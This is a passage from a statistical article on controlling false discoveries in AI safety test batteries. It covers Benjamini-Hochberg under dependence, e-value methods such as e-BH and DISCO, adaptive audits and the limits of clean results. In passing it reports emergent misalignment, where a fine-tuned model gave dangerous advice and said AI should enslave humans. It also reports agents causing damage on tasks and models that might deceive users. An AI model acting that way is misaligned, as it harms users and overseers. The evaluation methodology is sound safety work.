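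Real data can behave similarly. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, shuffled the group labels of biological datasets so that any finding would be false, then applied Benjamini-Hochberg. One dataset covered about 65 metabolites, small molecules produced by the body. With a target of 5%, the procedure reported nothing in about 96% of 10,000 shuffles, but in some of the others it reported as many as 85% of the metabolites. In data on DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, a single shuffle could produce false findings at up to 20% of the sites tested.

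Kanduri and colleagues show that when tests are strongly correlated, even a long list of findings may contain no real ones. They suggest checking how closely the reported findings correlate with one another, and rerunning the analysis on shuffled data to see how often chance produces a list of that length.

### When Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the average

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR within its target under a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, a higher score for an absent behaviour must never make high scores for the other behaviours less likely. To state it exactly, let X be the list of all test statistics, and call a set D of possible outcomes increasing if raising any of the statistics never takes an outcome out of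 D. For every increasing set D and every true null hypothesis i, the probability

P(X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x)

must not fall as x rises.

For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. The statistics for real effects can be correlated with one another in any way. The example with a correlation of 0.3 meets this condition, so Benjamini-Hochberg would keep the FDR within its target there, even though individual lists would be erratic. The condition also holds if a single hidden variable, such as the judge's strictness, pushes all the scores in the same direction and they are otherwise independent.

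A safety battery can violate the condition, for example by testing the same responses for excessive refusal and excessive compliance. A response cannot count as both, so a high count of one makes a high count of the other less likely. The violation may do little harm in practice. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention that for two negatively correlated normal statistics, the error rate exceeds its usual target only very slightly when both null hypotheses are true.

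Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, to get a guarantee that holds under any form of dependence. For 200 tests the sum is about 5.9, so a target of 10% becomes 1.7%, and the threshold for the k-th smallest p-value falls from 0.0005k to 0.000085k. In the earlier table of invented counts, the corrected procedure would flag two behaviours instead of five, the same two that Bonferroni flagged. The corrected threshold does not exceed Bonferroni's 0.00025 until the third rank, so the corrected procedure offers little or no advantage over Bonferroni for a model with few failures.

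Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction gives up a lot of power to protect against a worst case that they themselves describe as "quite bizarre" and rare in practice. In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, the correction made very long lists of false discoveries rarer and shorter but did not eliminate them. Kanduri and colleagues recommend it as a compromise for researchers who can accept some loss of power. Procedures based on e-values can also work without any condition on the dependence.

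Storey's method, which gains power by estimating the share of true nulls, is less robust to dependence. Kim and van de Wiel (2008) found in *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems* that it did not adequately control the FDR in simulations with correlated variables.

### One cause, many flags

Several flags can also appear together because they are all true and have the same cause. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by giving dangerous advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI later linked it to a pattern in the model's internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", and could strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by changing that pattern.

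If one finished model deceives, flatters and sabotages more often than the tolerances allow, all three flags in its screen are correct, even if the behaviours have a shared cause like this. The shared cause becomes a source of error when the tester wants to draw conclusions about the training method, because an accident in one training run could shift dozens of behaviours at once.

The share of false discoveries depends on what counts as a discovery. Suppose 40 of the 200 behaviours are present, all from one cause and all with tiny p-values. With a target of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg will flag about 44 behaviours, the 40 real ones and about 4 of the other 160. About 9% of the flags are false, within the target. But if the tester counts causes, the 40 real flags are one discovery and the 4 false flags are four more, so 80% of the discoveries are false.

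The 40 real flags also make it easier for unrelated behaviours to get onto the list. At rank 44 the p-value threshold is 0.022, whereas a behaviour on its own would need a p-value of 0.0005. The 10% target applies to the whole list, and here nearly all the errors are among the few flags that don't share the common cause.

Counting behaviours and counting faults are both reasonable. Someone who has to protect users needs to know about all 40 behaviours, because each can do its own kind of harm. But 44 flags with an FDR of 10% could badly mislead someone who is trying to repair the model and wants to know how many separate faults to look for.

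### Resampling whole families of prompts

When a tester compares a model with an earlier version, shuffling can preserve both kinds of dependence. Shuffling model labels within each prompt, as described earlier, supports conclusions only about the prompts in the battery. To generalise to new prompts, the tester can instead swap the two models' labels for a whole family of related prompts at a time, again keeping each transcript's scores together. The null data then also preserve similarities within families.

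The drawback is that there are fewer ways to shuffle. With G families there are 2^G possible sets of swaps, so a one-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2^G. With four families, the minimum is 1/16, or about 0.06, so no difference can be significant at the 5% level. To reach the threshold of 0.0005 for the top rank in a battery of 200, a behaviour needs at least 11 families.

A test against a fixed tolerance has no labels to swap, but the tester can repeatedly draw whole families at random with replacement and recalculate the violation rate to measure how much it varies. This is a form of the bootstrap, and it needs many families too. When Qiu tested it on the mathematics problems from 10 templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. For the programming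 tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 53% with two repositories. With one, it gave 0%, because the variation between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports a similar problem with clustered standard errors, a common formula that adjusts for related questions. In simulations with little data, intervals based on them contained the true value less often than their stated coverage. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian models, which can represent differences between clusters directly.

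If there are only a few families, the correlation within them has to be estimated from other data. Qiu estimated the correlation within templates from other questions and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which raised their coverage to at least 93%. For the programming tasks, public results from 10 earlier systems were enough to raise coverage to 94% or 95%. A developer that has run the same battery on earlier models could do this without running more tests, although the correlation may differ for a new model.

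The adjustment worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With 10 templates, coverage was only 76%. Jailbreak tests often use this kind of score.

### Grouping behaviours

If several behaviours are likely to share a cause, the tester can test them as a group first. Geneticists do something similar when they look for DNA variants that affect the activity of a gene. Nearby variants are strongly correlated, so they often use permutations to correct for testing all the variants near a gene, and then apply Benjamini-Hochberg or a similar method across genes. Kanduri and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this two-step approach controlled the FDR better than applying Benjamini-Hochberg to all the tests at once.

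A safety tester could divide the 200 behaviours into 20 groups of 10, take the smallest p-value in each group, and compare it with the smallest p-values for the same group in shuffled data. The tester would then apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the 20 results. A cause that raises all 10 behaviours in a group would count as one discovery, and the tester could examine the members of that group afterwards.

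Benjamini and Yekutieli note that running Benjamini-Hochberg separately within each group controls the false discovery rate across all groups only if the groups are large and contain some real effects. If 18 of the 20 groups contain no real failures and each has a 10% chance of reporting a failure, the tester should expect false findings in about two of them.

The choice of null data is critical when testing groups. In *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013) examined 16 methods that test whether a set of related genes is associated with a disease. They shuffled the patient and control labels in 42 real datasets 50 times, so that no gene set should be associated with the disease, and ran each method on the shuffled data. At the 1% significance level, four of the methods produced between 4.8 and 37.9 times as many false positives as expected. The other 12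 had false positive rates between 0.5% and 2.5%.

All four failing methods sample genes rather than people, so they ignore the correlations between genes, as the random draws did in Efron's example of 15 killer T cell genes. The worst of them, GAGE, also treats comparisons between pairs of samples as independent when it combines them. GAGE had appeared to be among the most sensitive methods on the unshuffled data, which Tarca and colleagues attribute to its high false positive rate. A safety tester would likewise ignore the correlations between scores by comparing the ten deception scores with ten drawn at random from the rest of the battery.

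Grouping also requires the tester to guess which behaviours belong together before seeing the results. Few people would have grouped insecure code with remarks about enslaving humans before the experiments on emergent misalignment.

### Bounding the false flags in one list

A tester can put an upper limit on the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the list actually produced, rather than controlling its average, the FDR. Ebadi and colleagues point out that controlling the FDR at some level is much like keeping the FDP below that level with only 50% confidence. Their bounds for target-decoy competition offer higher confidence, but assume that each absent behaviour beats or loses to its decoy independently of the others. If one quirk of the judge makes 30 absent behaviours beat their decoys, few decoys will win and the bound will be far too low.

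Shuffling can provide a bound that allows for the correlations. The tester fixes the cutoff in advance, counts the flags in each shuffled dataset, and takes the 95th percentile of those counts instead of their average. In the example with 200 behaviours, the 95th percentile is 15 for independent tests and 38 for tests with a correlation of 0.3. If the real screen flags 50 behaviours, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 35 of them are real if the tests are independent, but only that at least 12 are real if they are correlated. Subtracting the average number of false flags, 10, would give an estimate of 40 real behaviours in both cases. With correlated tests and only 30 flags, the tester could not be 95% confident that any of them was real.

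## What do tests based on e-values guarantee instead?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) only under certain kinds of dependence between tests, and ordinary p-values require the tester to fix the number of runs in advance. E-values remove both restrictions but require stronger evidence. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, just as a small p-value is.

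### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets, run by run, that a model shows some behaviour in more than 5% of runs. A run that shows the behaviour multiplies the tester's money by 2.5, and a run that doesn't multiplies it by 0.921. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 0.921 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the tester loses money on average. The amount the tester holds at any point is an e-value for the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 5%.

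The two multipliers are likelihood ratios that compare a guessed violation rate of 12.5% with the 5% tolerance. They are 0.125 / 0.05 = 2.5 for a violation and 0.875 / 0.95 = 0.921 for a clean run. The test is valid for any guess above the tolerance, but the money grows fastest in the long run if the guess is right.

With 8 violations in 80 runs, the tester ends up with 2.5⁸ × 0.921⁷², or about $4.10, which is an e-value of 4.1. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. A test at the 5% level therefore needs $20 to reject the null hypothesis, so these data are well short of the threshold, although the exact binomial test gave them a p-value of 0.047.

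In exchange, the tester can look at the results at any time and decide whether to continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops when it looks significant will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. With e-values, the tester multiplies the values from successive batches. A second batch of 80 runs with 8 violations would raise the $4.10 to about $17, and a third would raise it to about $69. If the first 30 runs were all clean, only 8 cents would be left, and the tester could reasonably use the remaining runs to test other behaviours.

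Each bet must be fair given everything that came before it, and repeated runs of one scenario can break this condition. If 5% of all possible scenarios trigger the behaviour every time and the rest never do, the average rate is exactly at the tolerance, but 20 runs of one triggering scenario multiply the money by 2.5²⁰, or about 90 million. The tester can avoid this by betting once per scenario, on the share of its runs that are violations. A scenario whose runs are all violations then multiplies the money by only 2.5. E-values also don't protect against a judge whose false-positive rate exceeds the tolerance, because the judge's mistakes then make the money grow.

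### The e-BH rule

The counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values is called e-BH. The tester sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α,

then flags the behaviours with the k largest e-values. For 200 behaviours and a target FDR of 10%, the right-hand side is 10, so the k-th largest e-value has to be at least 2,000/k. A behaviour flagged alone needs an e-value of 2,000, and ten flagged together need at least 200 each.

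The proof is short. If the list contains R behaviours, every one of them has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Summing over the false flags gives

FDP ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the e-values of all absent behaviours).

Each of those e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the FDR is at most α. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence between behaviours. The guarantee holds even if a judge scores one transcript on 50 dimensions and the resulting e-values are strongly correlated.

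This protection is expensive. Here is the rule applied to the invented counts from the earlier battery of 200 behaviours, with the same bet on a rate of 12.5%:

| Rank k | Violations in 80 runs | E-value | Needed (2,000/k) | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4,400 | 2,000 | yes |
| 2 | 13 | 600 | 1,000 | no |
| 3 | 12 | 220 | 667 | no |
| 4 | 11 | 82 | 500 | no |
| 5 | 11 | 82 | 400 | no |

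No lower rank reaches its threshold either, so e-BH flags one behaviour, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg flagged five and Bonferroni two. A better guess of the violation rate would not have led e-BH to flag the second behaviour. That behaviour had 13 violations in 80 runs, and the most favourable fixed guess, the observed rate of 16.25%, gives an e-value of only 970.

More runs would help considerably, because the e-value of a real failure grows exponentially with the number of runs. With a true rate of 12.5%, it takes about 125 runs on average to reach 200 and about 180 to reach 2,000. A frequent failure is easy to flag even if it is the only one. Nine violations in a row give an e-value of about 3,800, which is enough to report that failure on its own, whereas the decoy competition described earlier could report nothing at a 10% target until it had ten winners.

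### Converting p-values

Many tests produce p-values, which the tester can convert. Madras and colleagues use the formula

E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes E = 1 / (2√p), and a p-value of 0.0001 is worth only 50. An e-value of 200 requires a p-value of about 0.000006. At rank ten of 200, Benjamini-Hochberg asks for 0.005, which is 800 times as large.

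A smaller κ reduces the evidence lost when very small p-values are converted to e-values. But even if the tester could pick the best κ for this purpose, about 0.12, an e-value of 200 would require a p-value of about 0.0002. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction also works under any dependence, and at rank ten it requires a p-value of at most 0.00085. This older correction is therefore the better choice here for a tester who has one p-value per behaviour from a fixed number of runs.

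If the tester knows how the e-values are distributed under the null hypothesis, they can first multiply them by a factor greater than 1, a refinement called boosting. For e-values converted from exact p-values with κ = 0.5 and a 10% target, the factor is at least 4.5, which relaxes the required p-value at rank ten to about 0.00012. Converting p-values to e-values still makes most sense when the tester wants to add batches or stop early.

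### Searching for unknown behaviours

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind study searches that start without a fixed list of behaviours. They define a behaviour discovery algorithm as a procedure that sends at most a fixed number of prompts to a target model and returns a set of rejected null hypotheses. A discovery is thus a pattern that should hold on new prompts, such as a type of request on which the model tends to fail, rather than a single striking failure.

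They compared five existing ways of searching, none of which includes a statistical test:

- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behaviour.
- Uniform probing spreads the prompts evenly over fixed categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but collects several answers to each prompt.
- Adaptive red teaming has a language model write difficult prompts in response to earlier answers.
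- An investigator agent keeps a log of all prompts and answers and uses it to plan the next ones.

The simplest repair is to run such a search on half of the prompts and test the resulting hypotheses on the other half. The tester then converts each p-value to an e-value and applies the e-BH rule. The tests must use fresh data because a hypothesis made up to fit some answers will naturally agree with those answers.

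The rule also requires K, the number of hypotheses, to be fixed beforehand. The proof divides by K and then takes averages, which fails if K depends on the evidence. If an agent stopped proposing hypotheses as soon as one looked strong, K would be small just when a false hypothesis had got a high e-value by chance. The safe choice for K is the largest number of hypotheses the search could test. One of the tasks allows 900 prompts in batches of 30, so K has to be 30. If the agent tests only 10 hypotheses, with three batches each, a lone finding needs an e-value of 300, whereas 100 would have been enough if the list had been fixed at 10.

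### How DISCO avoids the fixed number

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to use the number of hypotheses actually tested:

1. A language model, the selector, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. A separate call to the model writes a batch of prompts for that hypothesis, and the target model answers them.
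3. The agent runs a statistical test that it specified before the first batch, converts the p-value, and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
4. A hypothesis is frozen, which means it gets no more prompts, once its e-value reaches an upper limit or it has had a set number of batches. In the experiments with generative models, the limits were 50 and three batches, and the agent also abandoned any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99.
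5. When the prompts run out, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested, and adjusts the target rate to allow for the adaptive search.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. First, the limits for freezing a hypothesis are set in advance. Second, the selector sees only a coarse label for the evidence so far, such as weak, moderate or strong, and never the target's answers. Given these labels, the exact e-value of an absent behaviour does not further help predict how many hypotheses the selector will go on to test. Third, the distribution of the p-values under the null hypothesis is known. Fourth, the target's answer to a prompt does not depend on earlier prompts and answers, which is true of an unchanging model that starts each conversation afresh.

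The second assumption cannot hide the fact that a hypothesis has reached the upper limit, so the proof treats that event separately. If K̄ is the largest possible number of hypotheses, the bound is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H.

E_A is the average e-value of an absent behaviour whose e-value has stayed below the upper limit, taken at whichever allowed number of batches makes that average largest. P_H is the probability that an absent behaviour's e-value reaches the limit. Both come from simulation. With a 5% target, κ = 0.5, an upper limit of 200, three batches and at most 30 hypotheses, P_H is 0.00006 and the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and an upper limit of 50, absent behaviours reach the limit more often, and the bound rises to 12%.

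The third assumption would often fail in a safety screen, because behaviours well below the tolerance tend to have larger p-values than the assumed distribution predicts. Madras and colleagues give a version of the bound for this case, α + K̄ / (upper limit). With 30 hypotheses and a limit of 50, this bound is 60 percentage points above the target α, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing the gap to one point would require a limit of 3,000.

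### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues tried all these methods on five tasks, with Gemini, GPT and Claude models as the searching agents. In the two text tasks, the agents looked for dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English, and for contested topics on which a model answers without hedging words such as "may". The three image tasks were about which prompts produce orange cats, which activities produce pictures of right-handed people, and which patterns an image model can complete symmetrically.

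No list of the true behaviours exists, so they tested each reported behaviour on 100 fresh prompts. They counted a behaviour as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05, and used Storey's method to estimate the FDR from the new p-values. The table gives averages per search for some of the methods, and those that use e-values had a 10% target.

| Method | Verified, text tasks | FDR, text tasks | Verified, image tasks | FDR, image tasks |
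|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Self-report with e-BH | 0.5 | 1% | 2.4 | 19% |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive search with e-BH, K fixed | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Flag any e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

Across the five untested methods, the average FDR on the text tasks ranged from 27% to 93%. False discoveries can arise from inaccurate self-reports. For example, the image model gpt-image-2 predicted that it would often fail to complete dense or fragmented patterns, but it passed 99 of the 100 checks.

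Wrapping the searches in e-BH lowered the FDR on the text tasks to 2% or less, but reduced true discoveries by an average of 36% across all tasks. The strict e-BH threshold explains only part of that loss, since the wrapped searches also had half as many prompts to search with. On some image tasks the FDR stayed above the 10% target, and for self-reports on handedness it was 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that these searches sometimes produced hypotheses too vague to test properly. The e-BH guarantee doesn't cover such hypotheses, because it requires a valid test for each one.

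DISCO verified 7.1 behaviours per search on the text tasks, against 4.4 for the closest method with a guarantee, which also searches adaptively but has to fix K. The 7.1 is the average of two versions, one that hides the exact evidence from the selector (8.9) and one that shows it (5.3), so hiding the evidence apparently did no harm. On the symmetry task, no method that used running e-values verified more than about one behaviour per search.

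DISCO's guarantee in these experiments also requires that no absent behaviour reaches the upper limit. The probability of this is about 96% for the text tasks and 98% for the image tasks. If every discovery were false in the remaining cases, the overall FDR on the text tasks could be up to about 14%, although the estimates were far lower.

The method in the last row of the table flags a behaviour as soon as its e-value exceeds 10. It has no FDR guarantee, yet it made more discoveries than DISCO on the text tasks, and almost none were false. Like an uncorrected p-value threshold, it makes few false discoveries if most of the hypotheses an agent tests are true. But in simulations where real patterns were rare, its FDR exceeded the target, while DISCO's did not. A safety screen of a well-behaved model resembles those simulations more than it resembles the recipe task.

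The results are good evidence that e-BH and DISCO work when the measurements are reliable. In the text tasks, a program counted the words and hedges, so there were few judging errors. It is much harder to score whether a model deceived a user. The replication would not have revealed a consistent judging error, because the same kind of agent that found a behaviour also retested it.

### Two opposed null hypotheses

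Zhou and colleagues use e-values to test whether a system has any serious weakness at all. Evaluators often label only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results. They cannot use such a sample to estimate average performance, because they deliberately look for hard cases, but they can use it to test two null hypotheses.

The model's null hypothesis is that the system performs acceptably on every sufficiently common group of inputs, so rejecting it means that a weakness exists. The auditor's null hypothesis is that their strategy will find such a weakness within a set budget of cases, and rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

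To test whether the system's accuracy is below a threshold on any group of inputs, the auditor picks a group and bets that it is. If the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 58%, each correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.58 / 0.83 = 0.70, and each wrong one by 0.42 / 0.17 = 2.47. If the accuracy is in fact 58%, a starting stake of $1 takes about 17 cases on average to reach $20, the level for a 5% test. The auditor can switch to another group at any time, because if no group is below the threshold, no sequence of bets makes money on average.

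Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has useful power against the second null hypothesis before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find the weakness with the remaining cases. They also show that running both tests needs no correction for multiple testing, because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected.

The audits tested a simulated system that answered science questions and had planted weaknesses of different sizes. An auditor that knew where the weakness was needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to detect it. The best adaptive auditor started without that knowledge and learned to predict which questions the system would get wrong. It also adjusted the size of its bets and allowed for a slow start by splitting its stake among many possible starting points. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the weakness and passed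 the faulty system.

Such a pass correctly describes the result of the audit, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two coincide only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find any existing weakness eventually and the budget is large enough. Nobody can currently be sure of having such a strategy for a language model that might deceive users under rare conditions.

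They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, and the model's labels matched theirs 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category. The adaptive auditor sampled more often from categories with low accuracy and usually detected the problem. The procedure limits the chance of a wrong verdict on the whole system, but it does not control the FDR of a list of weaknesses.

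### Combining evidence from many streams

Someone who monitors a deployed model may want a single alarm that goes off if any of k behaviours exceeds its tolerance. The null hypothesis is that all k behaviours are within tolerance, and rejecting it does not show which behaviour exceeded its tolerance. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares several ways to combine a running e-value from each data stream into one test.

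Bonferroni divides the largest e-value by k. The alternatives are to average the e-values, which is better for detecting a single severe failure, or to multiply them, which is better for detecting many slight ones. Suppose one of 200 behaviours has an e-value of 10,000 and the others have 0.9 each. The average is about 51, enough to raise the alarm at the 5% level, while the product is less than 0.00001. If all 200 have an e-value of 1.1 instead, the average is only 1.1, but the product is about 190 million.

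Since a monitor rarely knows which to expect, Bharti and colleagues propose putting half of the money on each. They prove that this balanced test is nearly as fast as the better of the two in either situation. In simulations with 250 streams, the product raised no alarm within 1,000 time steps when about 1% of the streams were faulty, but it was the fastest method when 75% were. The balanced test was about as fast as the best method in both cases. The pattern was the same for a medical image model, both when its predictions were biased on at least eight of ten groups of images and in a version corrected on all groups but one.

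The product is valid only if the streams are independent, but scores that one judge gives to the same transcripts are dependent. If two e-values are always identical, their product is a square, whose expected value can be far above 1. The balanced test includes the product, so it has the same weakness. For a safety battery with shared transcripts, averaging the e-values is safer because their average is an e-value under any dependence.

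### Counting correct decisions without an answer key

E-values can also bound the number of true hypotheses in a set without identifying which ones are true. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) applies this to agents whose decisions nobody can mark as right or wrong. Its example is a coding agent that changes a program to make it faster. Running times vary, so each measurement is noisy evidence of whether a change helped.

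In the simplest version, each of M decisions has one e-value e against the hypothesis that the decision was correct. The estimated upper bound on the share of correct decisions is then

(1/M) × sum of max(2 − e, 0).

The term for a correct decision averages at least 1, because e averages at most 1, and the term for a wrong decision is never negative. The total is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true share. Converting the same e-values to p-values and using Storey's estimator could never give a tighter bound, because it would count every decision with an e-value of up to 2 as a full 2. The complete method can also give a lower bound, because it adds a second e-value against the hypothesis that the decision was wrong.

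An ordinary confidence interval can be unreliable when an agent reacts to its own results. Suppose an agent makes a good change, but a misleading measurement suggests it was bad, so the agent ships a harmful fix. The error in the first measurement has affected whether the second decision is correct. In an example by Cho and colleagues, a method that ignores this misses the true number of correct decisions 14.5% of the time, though it is meant to miss at most 10% of the time. Their method, which uses the same bets for every possible combination of right and wrong decisions, misses it 4.5% of the time.

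They tested the method on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model could propose up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a Python package for analysing networks. After each change, they timed the old and new code on randomly generated networks until one of the e-values reached 100 or they had 150 pairs of measurements. When a change had to save at least 5% of the running time to count as correct, the lower bound for Opus was about 15% and the upper bound for Haiku was 11%.

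These bounds are correct only on average, so the gap between them cannot be used as a significance test. The 90% confidence sets support a weaker conclusion, that both models made some changes that saved 10% or more. Cho and colleagues call the comparison a case study and not a rigorous evaluation, which is fair because it covers only one package and one kind of task. The same calculation could estimate how many behaviours in a safety battery exceed their tolerances, even when the evidence is too weak to flag any of them individually.

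## What does a controlled false discovery rate leave out?

The false discovery rate (FDR) describes only the behaviours that a screen flags. A screen that flags nothing has an FDR of zero, however badly the model behaves. A trivial false flag also counts the same as a serious one. The rate applies to the model's behaviour in the test, which may differ from its behaviour elsewhere.

### Missed failures

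The false non-discovery rate is the expected share of the unflagged behaviours that the model actually has. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) gives the formula

FNR = E[T / (m − R)],

where m is the number of behaviours tested, R is the number flagged, and T is the number of real failures among the m − R that the screen did not flag. According to *A stochastic process approach to false discovery control*, Genovese and Wasserman introduced this rate in 2002 and worked out which p-value threshold minimises it while keeping the FDR within a limit.

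In the earlier battery of 200 behaviours, 10 of them real, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flagged 5 behaviours and typically misses about 6 of the real ones. Missed failures then make up about 3% (6/195) of the unflagged behaviours. This figure is low mainly because most of the behaviours are absent, and it would be only 5% (10/200) if the screen flagged nothing. A safety tester will usually care more about the share of real failures that the screen misses, which is about 6 in 10 here. Planted behaviours can help to estimate that share.

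Failures that occur only in some runs are easy to miss. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested nine models as agents on 20 tasks. The smallest model caused damage on seven tasks, and the four most capable models each caused damage on one, but the remaining damage was no easier for an audit to find. If a task goes wrong in 20% of runs, an audit that runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the failure.

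### What zero violations can prove

Suppose a tester sees no violations in n independent runs. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives in its general form:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 0.99%, close to the 1% given by the shortcut 3/n. The runs are therefore good evidence against a failure rate above 1%, but a model that misbehaves on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of producing 300 clean runs.

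Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated violation rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench lowers the odds of an elevated rate by a factor of about 14 if that rate is 1%, but by only 23% if it is 0.1%. The table shows how many clean prompts a tester needs.

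| Aim | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of this rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Before a model is deployed, the odds that it is unsafe must fall to a level that depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the odds must fall a hundredfold. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare ones.

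In her results, when the elevated rate is 1%, no failures in 520 prompts gives 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a single failure does. Both results favour the lower rate because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The comparison does not mean that a clean result could cancel out a serious failure.

A test that better separates unsafe models from safe ones needs far fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke a violation, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to provoke a violation, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. For a rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. These success rates are hypothetical, and measuring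 the first one requires models known to have the fault. Kaur also warns that a campaign of 100 prompts is one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### Claiming that a capability is absent

Like Feng and colleagues, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the usual null hypothesis in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*. Their null hypothesis is that the model shows the capability at or above a threshold rate, and the tester must reject it to conclude that the capability is absent. When the capability is absent, a sequential version of their test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. They applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

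They also provide corrections, including Bonferroni's, for testing several capabilities at once. The correction requires fairly few extra runs here. With a threshold of 1%, clearing one behaviour takes 299 clean runs, and clearing 200 behaviours takes 826 clean runs for each, with a 5% limit on the chance of any mistake.

Controlling the FDR of the clearances would take fewer runs, but the rate would be misleading. Suppose 10 of the 200 behaviours occur at exactly the 1% threshold and the others never occur. With 310 runs per behaviour and a 5% FDR target, Benjamini-Hochberg would clear all 190 absent behaviours and, on average, 0.4 of the 10 that do occur. About 0.2% of the clearances would be wrong, but each real failure would have a 4% chance of being cleared.

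### Trivial findings and serious ones

A list of 90 real but trivial behaviours and 10 serious ones that are false discoveries has a false discovery proportion of 10%. It meets a 10% target even though every serious entry is wrong.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can produce such lists because its threshold loosens with every finding. In the battery of 200 behaviours, once 90 trivial ones are on the list, the next one needs a p-value of only 0.0455, instead of the 0.0005 it would need as the only finding. If the other 110 behaviours are all serious and occur exactly at their tolerances, about 5 of them will get onto the list.

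In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), mild flags far outnumber severe ones. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor grade the model's conduct from severity 0 to 4. The monitor flagged about 7,400 tasks at severity 1 or 2 and 34 at severity 3. If all 34 were false and the rest correct, only 0.5% of the flags would be false. OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting the severities separately. It also says that every severity-4 flag it has ever seen, apart from synthetic tests of the monitor, was a false positive, so the share of false flags can differ greatly between severities.

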